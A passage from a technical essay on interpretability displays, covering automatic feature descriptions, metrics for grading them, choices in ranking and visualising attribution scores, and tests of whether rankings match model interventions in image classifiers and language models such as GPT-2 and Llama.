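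Short excerpts can also omit the cause of an activation. Arora and colleagues found that, in the same Llama model, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. In later layers, an excerpt may highlight the word where the neuron was active but leave out the words that activated it. This is one reason their ADAG system doesn't use such excerpts to describe neurons.

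A similar mismatch occurs with SAE features. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined language models acting as judges, selected features that tracked summary quality, and looked up their descriptions on Neuronpedia. Only a few descriptions were directly about evaluating summaries. Features described as relating to numbers formed the largest identifiable group, and 36 percent of the described features concerned topics with no evident connection to evaluating text. The descriptions may be accurate for the text that activates the features most, but a reader couldn't tell from them why the features are useful to a judge.

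Descriptions of this kind can still be good enough to organise an attribution graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five excerpts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sort the features into named groups. This cost roughly 5 to 60 cents per graph. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, so the names were at least consistent with what the features did. On arithmetic, the names were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. The method ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features, all of which a human analyst would consider.

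### How reliable are the grades?

A description's score is of little use unless the test can detect likely mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets and six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron.

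| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the right description of a unit is "pet", recall can score "animal" just as highly, and precision can do the same for "dog". Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above both. Asking people whether a name fits a unit's top images measures recall, so the human ratings in Network Dissection couldn't penalise names for being too broad.

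The researchers turned this idea into two tests. They started with a neuron's correct concept and either deleted half of its labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added random labels until the concept was twice as common, which makes it too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score after either change. They tried 18 metrics on neurons from image and language models, and a metric passed if its score fell for more than 90 percent of neurons. Only five passed. These were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and two metrics that combine precision and recall, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

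The choice of test inputs also matters. Correlation fell for 99.9 percent of neurons after the researchers added labels, but for only 60 percent when they calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. Analysts often use this mixture because most units are rarely active, so a small random sample might contain no activity. Transluce's scores use 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, so they may also be too high for broad descriptions. Network Dissection's IoU passed both tests, so it is a sounder measure than the human ratings used to check it.

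Kopf and colleagues test in the other direction, starting with the name. They have an image generator produce pictures of it and compare the unit's activations on those pictures with its activations on ordinary photographs. This test catches names that are too broad but can miss names that are too narrow. A neuron for pets would respond strongly to generated dogs, so the narrower name "dog" would score well. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes the same trade-off for language models and uses both kinds of test. It also checks whether a description matches the text a model writes when the feature is amplified rather than removed. This last test comes closest to the check required for a relevance display, because it concerns the feature's effect.

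Even a well-chosen metric can fail if the test items reveal the answer. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and several excerpts with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests from Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. The false examples had 3.6 marked tokens on average and the true ones 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the false examples, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the descriptions, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read them.

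The descriptions still carry some information. On new excerpts without these clues, a model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right descriptions, and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen also did not find that the clues had changed the ranking of features. But high accuracy on a test with these clues is poor evidence that a particular name is right, and showing it next to the name could give readers false confidence.

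### Summaries of a whole display

Some tools go further and generate prose about the entire display. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains the 7-billion-parameter language model OLMo-2 to non-specialists. One page shows how much each input token influenced the output. Another compares the prompt's activations with average activations for different kinds of task. The third shows a graph of features from a cross-layer transcoder. On each page, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can read images, writes an explanation based on the chart and a text version of its main numbers.

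For the graph, the same model also names the features from the tokens that activate them most. The transcoder is small, with 512 features per layer, and many of the names are vague. On the prompt "The capital of France is", the graph includes "country-related terms", "country-related phrases" and "geographical references". The summary uses these names to describe the model as gradually assembling its knowledge of geography, but names this similar hardly support a distinction between stages.

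ELIA then checks the prose. Qwen extracts the factual claims from its own explanation, and a program compares those about numbers, rankings and connections with the stored data. For more interpretive claims, Qwen judges whether they are plausible given the data. Fixed rules limit what it can accept. The pass rates were high:

| Page | Claims that passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of input tokens | 181 of 204 | 88.7% |
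| Comparison with kinds of task | 150 of 155 | 96.8% |
| Feature graph | 297 of 308 | 96.4% |

The paper's text describes the scores for the feature graph as "uniformly perfect", but its own table shows 11 failures.

The check compares the summary only with the scores and stored feature names, so it doesn't catch errors in them. If the scoring method wrongly gave an irrelevant feature the highest score, the sentence "this feature had the most influence" would pass. A summary that repeated a wrong stored name would also pass.

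ELIA's check on interpretive claims is even weaker. It accepted a statement about what the early layers do partly because the statement agreed with a general principle about early layers, which applies equally to any prompt. It also accepted the claim that high activations suggested "strong confidence" in the output, on the grounds that late layers combine information. Neither the activations nor that principle shows how confident the model was, but the output probability would have shown it directly.

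Eidt and Feldhus tested the graph itself by intervention. On prompts about factual knowledge, code and literature, they removed the graph's highest-ranked features and paths and compared the effect with removing random ones. Removing the highest-ranked ones changed the output probability substantially more. This supports the ranking, though doing better than a random choice is a modest standard, and the experiment doesn't test the names or the prose.

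The researchers also tested ELIA with 18 computer science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience of language models. Novices answered 95 percent of the comprehension questions correctly, intermediate users 98 percent and experts 100 percent. The researchers suggest that the explanations reduced the advantage of experience, because the correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant. The study can't establish this, because the group was small, nobody used the charts without the explanations, and nearly all the answers were correct, perhaps because the questions were easy.

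The students preferred charts they could explore, and they praised a view that isolates one feature and its connections. The full graph often overwhelmed them, and they rated the heat map of input tokens lowest for ease of use. Although every page had written explanations, they often asked the person running the study for context.

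## Arranging the scores on the screen

A poor layout can mislead readers even when the scores are accurate and the names are good. Two displays of the same scores may put different units first, or make the same unit look dominant in one and minor in the other. Few layout choices have a single right answer, but each hides something, and readers can allow for that only if they know what the designer chose.

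### Activation or relevance first

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents several interactive displays for the image classifier GoogLeNet. In one, called a semantic dictionary, the user points at part of a photograph and sees the channels that are most active there. Each channel is shown as a picture, made by adjusting an image until it strongly activates that channel. The researchers preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths and degrees of droopiness.

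A semantic dictionary sorts channels by activation, so it shows what the network detected, whether or not that affected the answer. For the pet classifier described earlier, it would list grass first. The researchers also built a second view of the channels that contributed most to the output. Pointing at a channel shows where it was active and which classes it supports, and clicking on it shows the earlier channels that contributed to it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google Research's post announcing the work, includes a version that compares the evidence for two classes, Labrador retriever and tiger cat.

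Sorting channels by relevance is better for explaining a prediction, but it hides anything that the network detected but didn't use. If a user wants to know whether a classifier detected a watermark, a watermark channel with an activation of 9 and no effect on the prediction would be at the bottom of the list, among hundreds of inactive channels. Printing each channel's activation next to its relevance score would let the user tell them apart.

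Sorting by activation can also mislead because activations often aren't comparable between units. If the grass unit sometimes reaches 30 and the ear unit never exceeds 2.5, an activation of 9 is ordinary for the grass unit, but an activation of 2 is very high for the ear unit. Dividing each activation by the unit's usual maximum gives 30 percent for grass and 80 percent for ears, which reverses the order.

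### How many units to list

Lucid, the software library released with the 2018 article, includes example code for a semantic dictionary. At each position, the display shows the four most active of the example layer's 528 channels, but not how much of the activity the other 524 account for. The display opens at the position with the highest single activation, which a new user could easily mistake for the most important part of the image.

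A short list can leave out most of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues measured this for the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16, averaging over 250 photographs:

| Share | Channels that hold this share of positive relevance | Channels whose removal lowers the output by this share |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 58 | 14 |
| 90% | 74 | 16 |
| 95% | 100 | 20 |

The second list is much shorter, perhaps partly because the channels that count against the class stay in place and offset the remaining positive ones. A cut-off could be based on either column, but the first gives a list four to five times as long. Language models also need long lists. Arora and colleagues found that controlling how a model matches verbs to subjects takes on the order of 100 neurons.

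Few readers want to see 100 entries for one prediction, and Olah and colleagues warn that going through all the channels with slight effects would take hours. It is sensible to list a few units and add up the rest, but a single total for the rest can be misleading. In the gardening example, the four contributions to the logit of 2.5 were 0.9 for person, 1.8 for plant, −1.2 for table and 1.0 for arm. If a display lists only plant and arm, which add up to 2.8, the remainder is −0.3. This looks negligible, but it combines 0.9 in favour of gardening with 1.2 against. Splitting the remainder into two rows, one positive and one negative, would show both effects.

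Subtracting the listed scores from the output gives the total for the unlisted units only if all the scores add up to the output. Scores from removing one unit at a time generally don't, so the analyst can instead remove all the unlisted units together and report how much the output changes.

### Negative scores

A display can leave out negative scores, sort all units by absolute size, or list the negative ones separately. Leaving them out would hide the table unit in the gardening example. Sorting by absolute size puts table second, and a reader who misses the minus sign would conclude that tables helped the classifier recognise gardening. Separate lists headed "for gardening" and "against gardening" make this mistake less likely. They also show that a unit with a negative score was active and lowered the logit, not inactive.

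A channel can raise a class score at one location and lower it at another. If it adds 3.0 at a dog's head and subtracts 2.9 at a sofa, its net score is 0.1, and it drops off the list. Reporting its positive and negative totals separately would keep it on the list.

Negative influences inside the network are even harder to display. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) point out that standard tools don't suit these influences because the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. A unit that other units strongly suppress has an activation of zero, just like a unit that had nothing to respond to. The researchers look for images that both strongly excite and strongly inhibit the same feature, then split each image into an exciting part and an inhibiting part so that a viewer can see both.

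### One score, three bars

Many displays turn scores into percentages, but there are several totals to divide by. In the gardening example, the net total is 2.5, the positive contributions add up to 3.7, and the absolute values add up to 4.9:

| Unit | Contribution | Share of net score | Share of positive total | Share of total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.9 | 36% | 24% | 18% |
| Plant | 1.8 | 72% | 49% | 37% |
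| Table | −1.2 | −48% | – | 24% |
| Arm | 1.0 | 40% | 27% | 20% |

The plant unit's bar could therefore fill almost three quarters of the width, half of it, or just over a third. All three percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one might call the plant unit decisive or merely the largest of several influences, depending on which one it is.

The share of the net score is the easiest to explain, since it relates each unit to the output. But it stops being useful when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the table unit contributed −3.6 instead of −1.2, the net score would be 0.1 and the plant unit's share would be 1,800 percent. Its share of the positive total would still be 49 percent. Its share of the total size would fall to 25 percent, which reflects the larger negative contribution but does not show how much of the output the unit accounts for.

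Another common choice is to give the largest unit a full bar and scale the others to match. This makes the order easy to see, but the top unit's bar looks the same whether it contributed 1.8 or 0.02. The safest option is to print the raw contribution and say what any percentage is a percentage of. Neuronpedia's feature pages do this when they show how closely a feature's direction lines up with individual neurons. One page lists the top three neurons at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 percent in a column labelled "% of L₁", meaning the share of the total absolute size. From this, a reader can work out that about 98 percent lies in other neurons.

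Bars that represent activations also need a scale. In Lucid's example, the scale is fixed, and an activation of 1,000 gets a bar as tall as the channel's picture. Users can therefore compare bars across positions and photographs, but an activation of 50 gets a bar less than six pixels high.

### Grouping similar units

Near-duplicate features distort a ranking. If two features that represent the same idea contribute 0.6 each, both rank below a feature that contributes 0.9, although together they contribute 1.2. Grouping them solves this and shortens the list.

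Olah and colleagues form groups with matrix factorization. They write a layer's activations as a table, with a row for each position in the image and a column for each channel, and approximate it with a small number of groups. Each group has a map of positions and a mixture of channels, so it shows where the network detected something and which channels detected it. They allow only positive mixtures, which in their experience gives more meaningful groups.

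The user can choose what the groups should reproduce. Groups that reproduce the activations show what the network detected, while groups that reproduce the gradients show what would change its answer. Olah and colleagues recommend groups that reproduce the attributions for explaining the answer the network gave, although their main example uses activations. The groups are specific to one image, so the third group for one photograph does not correspond to the third group for the next.

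Grouping units by activation can hide their opposite effects on a prediction. The VGG16 channels for round buttons and for keyboard layouts, described earlier, are active in similar places, but one raises the "remote control" score and the other lowers it. If one contributed 0.8 and the other −0.7, a "buttons" group would score 0.1 and look irrelevant. A display that groups units should at least let the user open a group and see each member's score.

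### Monitor and the two decimals

Transluce's Monitor, released in October 2024, combines several of these choices in a display for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The user chats with the model and then inspects its neurons, which are labelled with the automatic descriptions from the previous section. In activation mode, Monitor lists the neurons most active on the selected text. In attribution mode, the user picks a token from the model's answer and sees the neurons that contributed most to it. Monitor also groups related neurons, and the user can describe a concept in words to strengthen or suppress the matching neurons.

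In the best-known example, Llama answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8, and Monitor displayed clusters of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Either association could explain the mistake, because 9.11 comes after 9.8 when the numbers are read as dates or as chapter and verse. Suppressing such neurons made the model give the right answer.

This pattern is much easier to spot in clusters than in a list of separate neurons. But the question has only two possible answers, so a disturbance that only weakens the wrong answer can produce the right one. A more convincing test would use many pairs of numbers and compare the results with those from suppressing random neurons. The cluster names may also mislead, since the same lab found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. The experiment can show that these neurons affect the answer, but not that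 the model treats the decimals as verses.

### Drawing units on the image

Displays for image classifiers usually also show where each unit was active. Designers often highlight only the positions where the activation is above a threshold. In their gardening and fishing examples, Zhou and colleagues set the threshold separately for each photograph, keeping the top fifth of a channel's activations. Their Network Dissection method instead uses one threshold per channel for the whole dataset.

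Suppose that this dataset threshold is 6 for a plant channel with a 7-by-7 activation map, and compare two photographs:

| Photograph | Highest activation | Positions highlighted with a threshold per image | Positions highlighted with the dataset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1 | About 10 | 0 |
| Greenhouse | 12 | About 10 | 30 |

The per-image threshold highlights the same area in both images, so the reader can't tell that the channel hardly responded to the office. The dataset threshold makes the difference obvious, but it can leave a highly ranked unit with a blank image. The arm unit in the gardening example had an activation of only 0.5, but its large weight gave it a contribution of 1.0. A note such as "active below its usual level" would be more helpful than an unexplained blank image.

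Reference examples raise the same problem. Achtibat and colleagues black out the parts of each example whose relevance is below a threshold, such as 40 percent of the highest value in that image, to focus attention on what a channel responds to. Because the threshold is relative to that value, some part of the image always remains visible, even when the highest value is very low.

#### Enlarging a coarse map

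On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each value in a 7-by-7 map covers a 32-by-32-pixel square. Most software smooths the enlarged map by blending neighbouring values. If neighbouring positions have activations of 10 and 0, the pixel halfway between them gets a value of 5, which the network never computed. Applying a threshold to the smoothed map produces a curved outline that can be mistaken for an object boundary detected by the network. Lucid's semantic dictionary leaves the grid as it is and draws a square around the selected cell, which looks cruder but shows the map's resolution better. The square is still only a rough guide, because activations in deep layers also depend on surrounding parts of the image.

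#### Colour and brightness

A rainbow colour scale can make smooth changes in value look like sharp boundaries, because it changes from green to yellow to red. Signed scores need a scale with a neutral colour at zero. Achtibat and colleagues use blue for negative relevance, white for zero and red for positive, and divide every value by the largest absolute value. If the highest value is 8 and the lowest is −2, the map runs from full red to pale blue. Scaling positive and negative values separately would make the −2 look as strong as the 8.

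A single extreme value can also make everything else look blank. If one pixel has a relevance of 100 and the rest are below 5, nearly the whole map is white. Setting the top of the scale at the 99th percentile makes the rest visible, but then a reader can't tell how extreme that pixel was.

When a display has one heat map per unit, the designer must also decide whether to scale each map to its own maximum or all of them to a common one. Separate scaling gives every unit some bright red, even those that barely mattered. Achtibat and colleagues used a common maximum to compare the button channels, so a channel with little relevance stayed pale.

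Even when maps share a scale, a less important unit can look stronger than a more important one. In one photograph of a dog, the eye concept looks brighter than the fur concept, although fur contributed more to the prediction, because the eye's relevance is concentrated in a small area. If fur contributes 4 points spread over 8,000 pixels and the eye contributes 1 point over 500 pixels, the eye has four times as much relevance per pixel. Brightness shows this concentration, so each map also needs to show its total relevance.

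### The concept atlas

Achtibat and colleagues also developed the concept atlas, which combines the heat maps of several channels in one image. They divide the photograph into patches of similar pixels and add up each channel's relevance within each patch. The colour of a patch shows its most relevant channel, and coloured dots show the second most relevant.

In the atlas for the northern flicker, the red-spot channel is prominent at the head, as it is in its own heat map. It also ranks second in the tail, which has a red stripe. A reader who looked only at the bird's head in an ordinary heat map could easily have missed this.

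The atlas shows which channel ranked first in each patch, but not how far ahead it was. In a photograph of a tabby cat, a channel for cat-like features ranked first or second in most parts of the image, yet it accounted for only 5.8 percent of the total relevance. A patch also gets a colour even if it hardly mattered to the prediction, unless the analyst sets a threshold to leave such patches blank. Using single pixels instead of patches shows smaller details but can make the atlas noisy.

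The user can also select one region and rank the channels within it. At the bottom of the cat photograph, which included some flowers, the top two channels responded to flowerpots (6.1 percent of the region's relevance) and pasture (5.4 percent). The ranking for the whole photograph had included no channels related to flowers, so a cut-off that works for the whole image can hide what the network used in one part of it.

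### From ranked units to translated text

Neuronpedia offers several kinds of display for language models. As of late November 2026, users can search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by description or by running their own text through a model to find the best matches. The second method is close to sorting by activation, whereas the site's attribution graphs estimate effects on the output. Users can also amplify or suppress features. In November, the site added 8.6 million ordinary neurons from nine models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) introduced a separate display for more than 36,000 attention heads.

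Some of the newest tools translate the model's internal state into words instead of ranking units. The Jacobian lens, added in July 2026, lists words that represent this state at a given point. Neuronpedia demonstrates it by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" was at the top of the lens's list. Users can swap one word for another inside the model and see whether the answer changes, though it is easy to make the swap too strong in smaller models.

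Natural language autoencoders produce whole passages. One model turns an activation vector into text, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that text, which provides a score for the translation. Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that these translations can include confabulations, or incorrect explanations.

These displays are easier to read than a list of features, but they don't show how much each part of the internal state contributed to the answer. "Spiders" at the top of the list is good evidence that the model represented the animal, but the list doesn't show which units produced that representation or how the model got from spiders to eight. A paragraph also has no bars, signs or remainder, so readers can't see what it leaves out.

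*Sparse Readout Prism*, from September 2026, reports that the token a lens gives can also change with the text used to fit the lens. The paper splits each lens score into contributions from a few features, and the dominant feature stayed the same when the token changed. Removing features shifted the differences between token scores in proportion to the features' contributions. Researchers can therefore use the contributions to replace a list of words with a ranking of units that they can test.

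### What to state next to the scores

Olah and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their own displays. They doubted that a channel always means the same thing, because they had found some that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. They also said that no attribution method was clearly right. They multiplied activations by gradients, and for the maps of positions they changed how gradients pass through one type of layer, because the usual calculation produced a distracting checkerboard pattern. That change may well be reasonable, but users need to know about it because it alters the scores as well as their appearance. They thought a trustworthy interface should not lead people to draw false conclusions from accurate information.

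A short caption can prevent many such conclusions. For a gardening display that lists only the plant and arm units, it could contain these details:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit type | Channels, each summed over all positions |
| Layer | Last convolutional layer |
| Target | Gardening logit, 2.5 |
| Method | Activation times weight |
| Baseline | Zero |
| Not shown | Two units, contributing 0.9 and −1.2, or −12% of the logit in total |
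| Ranking tested? | Not needed, because removing a unit from a linear layer has exactly the effect shown |

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, state that their scores can be negative and aren't probabilities, and that a component's number applies only to one layer and one fitted version of the lens. Without the note about numbering, a user might assume that component 40 in one layer corresponds to component 40 in the next.

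For units in earlier layers, the last row of the caption has to describe an experiment or say "not tested". Neuronpedia similarly shows when a feature's name has no test results. For example, its page for one feature in layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B-IT describes the feature as responding to the beginnings of web addresses. The page also identifies the model that wrote the description and the text used to find examples, and it shows "No Scores" where a test result would appear.

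## Checking the ranking against the model

A ranking of units implies predictions about the model. If one unit has a score of 3 and another has a score of 1, removing the first should change the target more than removing the second. An analyst can test the ranking by removing units and measuring how much the target changes.

### What a faithful score has to do

Madsen and colleagues turned this idea into a definition of faithfulness with two parts. The first part, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance ξ:

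|measured change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The analyst calculates the predicted change from the scores, without running the altered model. In the B-cos example above, the second input contributed 3.2, but removing it lowered the output by 3.92. The error is 0.72, so the score passes with a tolerance of 1 but fails with a tolerance of 0.5.

The second part, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the intervention. Otherwise the measured change may only reflect how the model handles an unfamiliar state. For input tokens, the model must have seen hidden tokens during training. For internal units, Madsen and colleagues ask that edits stay within the range of values observed on real inputs. Setting a sparse feature to zero usually meets this condition because most features are zero most of the time, but multiplying the Texas features by −4, as in the Dallas experiment, does not.

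The definition is useful because it requires the analyst to name the interventions and the tolerance in advance, so the scores can fail the test. But it suits Steerling-8B, whose developers built it to satisfy the definition, much better than ordinary models. Few models train with units missing, so a strict reading would rule out nearly every ablation experiment. The range check is also weaker than the principle behind it, because it can pass two values that are each normal but never occur together. For an ordinary model, it seems best to treat validity as a matter of degree and to report which replacement values the test used.

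### A test procedure

For a display that explains one prediction, a reasonable test has six steps:

1. Remove the units in ranked order, a few at a time, and record the target after each removal. Repeat this with several random orders.
2. Change units one at a time and compare each measured effect with the effect that the score predicts.
3. Calculate the agreement once for the size of the effects and once for their direction.
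4. Repeat the comparison using only units that were active on the input.
5. Replace the model's trained weights with random ones and make the display again.
6. Run the method on inputs for which the cause of the output is known.

The random orders are needed because removing almost any large set of units does some damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* draws its random units from outside the tested set and matches them to that set in number and type, so that it compares attention heads with attention heads. Even a matched random set is a weak comparison if most of its units do nothing on the input. Removing units in order of activation is a stricter comparison, which shows whether the scores add any information beyond how active each unit is.

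Size and direction need separate checks because a method can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose that four units have these scores and effects:

| Unit | Score | Measured fall in the target when removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| B | −2.0 | 1.6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If we ignore the signs, the two columns rank the units identically, so the rank correlation is 1. With the signs, it drops to 0.4. A display would correctly show B as the second most influential unit but wrongly list it as evidence against the answer.

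The fourth step matters because removing a unit whose activation is already zero has no effect, so a method can look accurate just by giving inactive units low scores. Suppose five of ten units are inactive, and a method scores them all at zero but ranks the five active ones in exactly the reverse of the correct order. The rank correlation is still 0.72 over all ten units, but it is −1 over the active units alone.

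Randomising the weights shows whether a display depends on what the model learned. If a heat map looks much the same afterwards, it probably reflects edges in the image or artefacts of the method. Fake-CAM would fail this test because its map never changes. To test a ranking of units, it makes sense to randomise only the layers after those units. Their activations then stay the same, but the network uses them differently, so the relevance scores should change. A ranking by activation would not change. Passing this test shows only that the scores depend on the weights, which can also be true of a bad method.

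### Testing SHAP scores on GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) ran several of these checks in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7. The inputs were sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative.

They first trained two probes, small classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activations. One was linear and the other was a neural network with one hidden layer. Given the SAE features at a sentence's last token, the probes identified the sentiment correctly 76 and 74 percent of the time. The researchers then scored the features' contributions to each probe's output with SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient times the difference from a baseline. They also used the probe's weights as a simple comparison.

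They changed features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the next-token logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful" changed. In some experiments they set a feature to zero, and in others they increased its activation, which is called steering. They compared each altered run with a run that used the SAE's unedited reconstruction of the activations, so that reconstruction error did not count as an effect.

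For the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. For the linear probe, they give identical scores by definition. Their agreement with the measured effects was much weaker. These are the rank correlations for 116 features, using scores averaged over 2,000 sentences and steering at the last token:

| Scores | Linear probe, size | Linear probe, direction | Neural-network probe, size | Neural-network probe, direction |
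|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times difference | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.01 | – |

After correction for the number of tests, the results for size remained significant except those for the probe weights and for gradient times difference on the neural-network probe. For direction, only the result for the linear probe's weights was significant.

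Small samples gave unstable results. In one random draw of 20 features, the linear probe's SHAP scores correlated at −0.08 with the size of the effects, but the average correlation over ten such draws was 0.26. A test of the ten or twenty units in a typical display could easily give a misleading result by chance.

#### One sentence at a time

The researchers also compared scores for individual sentences with the averaged scores, using 100 sentences and setting features to zero. For each sentence, they tested the 20 features with the largest scores of each kind. For the linear probe, the average correlations were:

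| | Per-sentence scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| Size, all features | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Size, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Direction, all features | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.14 | −0.31 |

Per-sentence scores seemed much better than averaged scores at ranking features by the size of their effects, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only active features. With the neural-network probe, the averaged scores were then clearly better, at 0.37 against 0.08. The per-sentence scores had looked good mostly because they reflected which features were active. They did contain some further information, since correlations of 0.18 and 0.15 remained for the two probes in a separate analysis that adjusted for activation strength.

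The per-sentence scores were still better than the averaged scores for direction, but mainly because the averaged scores did so badly. Correlations of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other are too weak to trust the sign of any one feature's score.

The poor result for the averaged scores may be largely an artefact of the baseline. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is

*w* × (average activation on the test sentences − average activation on the baseline sentences)

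Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the two averages should be nearly equal. If *w* is 2 and the averages are 0.50 and 0.52, the score is −0.04. A different baseline sample with an average of 0.48 would give +0.04, so the sign depends largely on which 100 sentences form the baseline. One unlucky sample could produce negative correlations across many test sentences, because they all share the same signs. This would also explain why the plain weights predicted direction better.

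#### Adding and deleting a word

Xie and Al-Moubayed then made pairs of sentences with a known difference in sentiment, either by deleting a sentence's only word on their sentiment list or by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of the deletions and 70 percent of the insertions, so the measure worked, though not very reliably.

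A good method should score the features that the edit changed higher than the others. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature ranks above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random scoring would give 0.5. Per-sentence SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence, which is plausible because a feature that has switched off leaves little to attribute. But the inserted clause was also at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word could have been much earlier. Deleting a final clause, or inserting a word near the beginning, would help separate the effect of position from the effect of the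 type of edit.

#### The probe and the language model

The main difficulty with the study is that its scores explained a probe, while the effects it measured were in GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know whether the features affected the language model. But a probe can use information that the language model doesn't use. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes accurately recovered information from randomised representations.

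For the linear probe, SHAP gives each feature its exact contribution relative to the baseline, so replacing a feature with its baseline value would change the probe's output by exactly that feature's score. Errors in the SHAP scores therefore can't explain the probe's weak correlations. They could be due to GPT-2 using the features differently than the probe does, to averaging, or to "wonderful" and "awful" being a poor measure of sentiment.

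The study is therefore good evidence against presenting an explanation of a probe as an explanation of the language model. It is much weaker evidence that SHAP or integrated gradients would fail if applied to GPT-2's own output. To test that, the scores and the interventions would both have to target the same logit difference.

Methods that explain the same function and share a baseline can agree and still be wrong about a different function. Methods can also disagree widely. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scores from integrated gradients and RelP for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods selected sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks with an intersection over union of 0.23. The sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

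### What the watermark contributed

A removal test can also correct a conclusion that seems obvious from a display. For example, a reader who saw the earlier heat map of the safe could easily have concluded that the network recognised the safe only because of the watermark.

Achtibat and colleagues removed the 20 watermark channels and tracked the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The channels were helpful but not decisive, so the researchers concluded that the network could also use legitimate features of the safe.

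That is probably right, but the test didn't compare the result with zeroing 20 other channels, so we can't tell how much of the change would have come from removing any 20 active channels. Setting a channel to zero also removes its responses in the rest of the photograph. The most direct check would be to paint over the watermark and run the network again, and to add it to photographs of safes that lack one.

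The watermark could still be harmful despite this result, because evidence that makes little difference for a clear photograph could decide the answer for a blurry one. Removing the channels permanently would be a crude solution, since at least one of them also helps the network recognise pumas and spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the problem only for the affected classes.

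### A benchmark for rankings

Matryoshka Attribution came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. The benchmark tests whether a method can find a model's circuit for a task, meaning the parts and connections responsible for the model's behaviour on that task. The tasks are completing sentences with the right name, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions, and answering school science questions.

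The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts and replaces the rest with their values on a contrasting input. If *m* is the difference between the logits of the original and contrasting answers, the faithfulness of the kept parts is

*f* = (*m* with only these parts kept − *m* with nothing kept) / (*m* for the full model − *m* with nothing kept)

For example, if the logit difference is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced, and 2.5 with the top 5 percent of parts kept, then *f* is 4.5/6, or 0.75. The benchmark measures *f* at ten sizes between 0.1 and 100 percent of the model and joins the results into a curve. It then calculates two scores:

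- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Zero is best.

CPR favours methods that find units supporting the answer, while CMD is meant for explaining everything the model does, including what works against the answer.

#### Flaws in the scores

CPR has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can offset failures at others. A curve at 0 for half the range and at 2 for the other half has a CPR of 1, the same as a curve that matches the model everywhere. The CMD would be 1 for the first curve and 0 for the second.

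CPR also gives most weight to large circuits. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness must rise from roughly 0 to 1 as the share of kept parts goes from 50 to 100 percent. Circuits that keep at most 1 percent of the parts make up only a hundredth of the range, although these sizes matter most for a display that people have to read.

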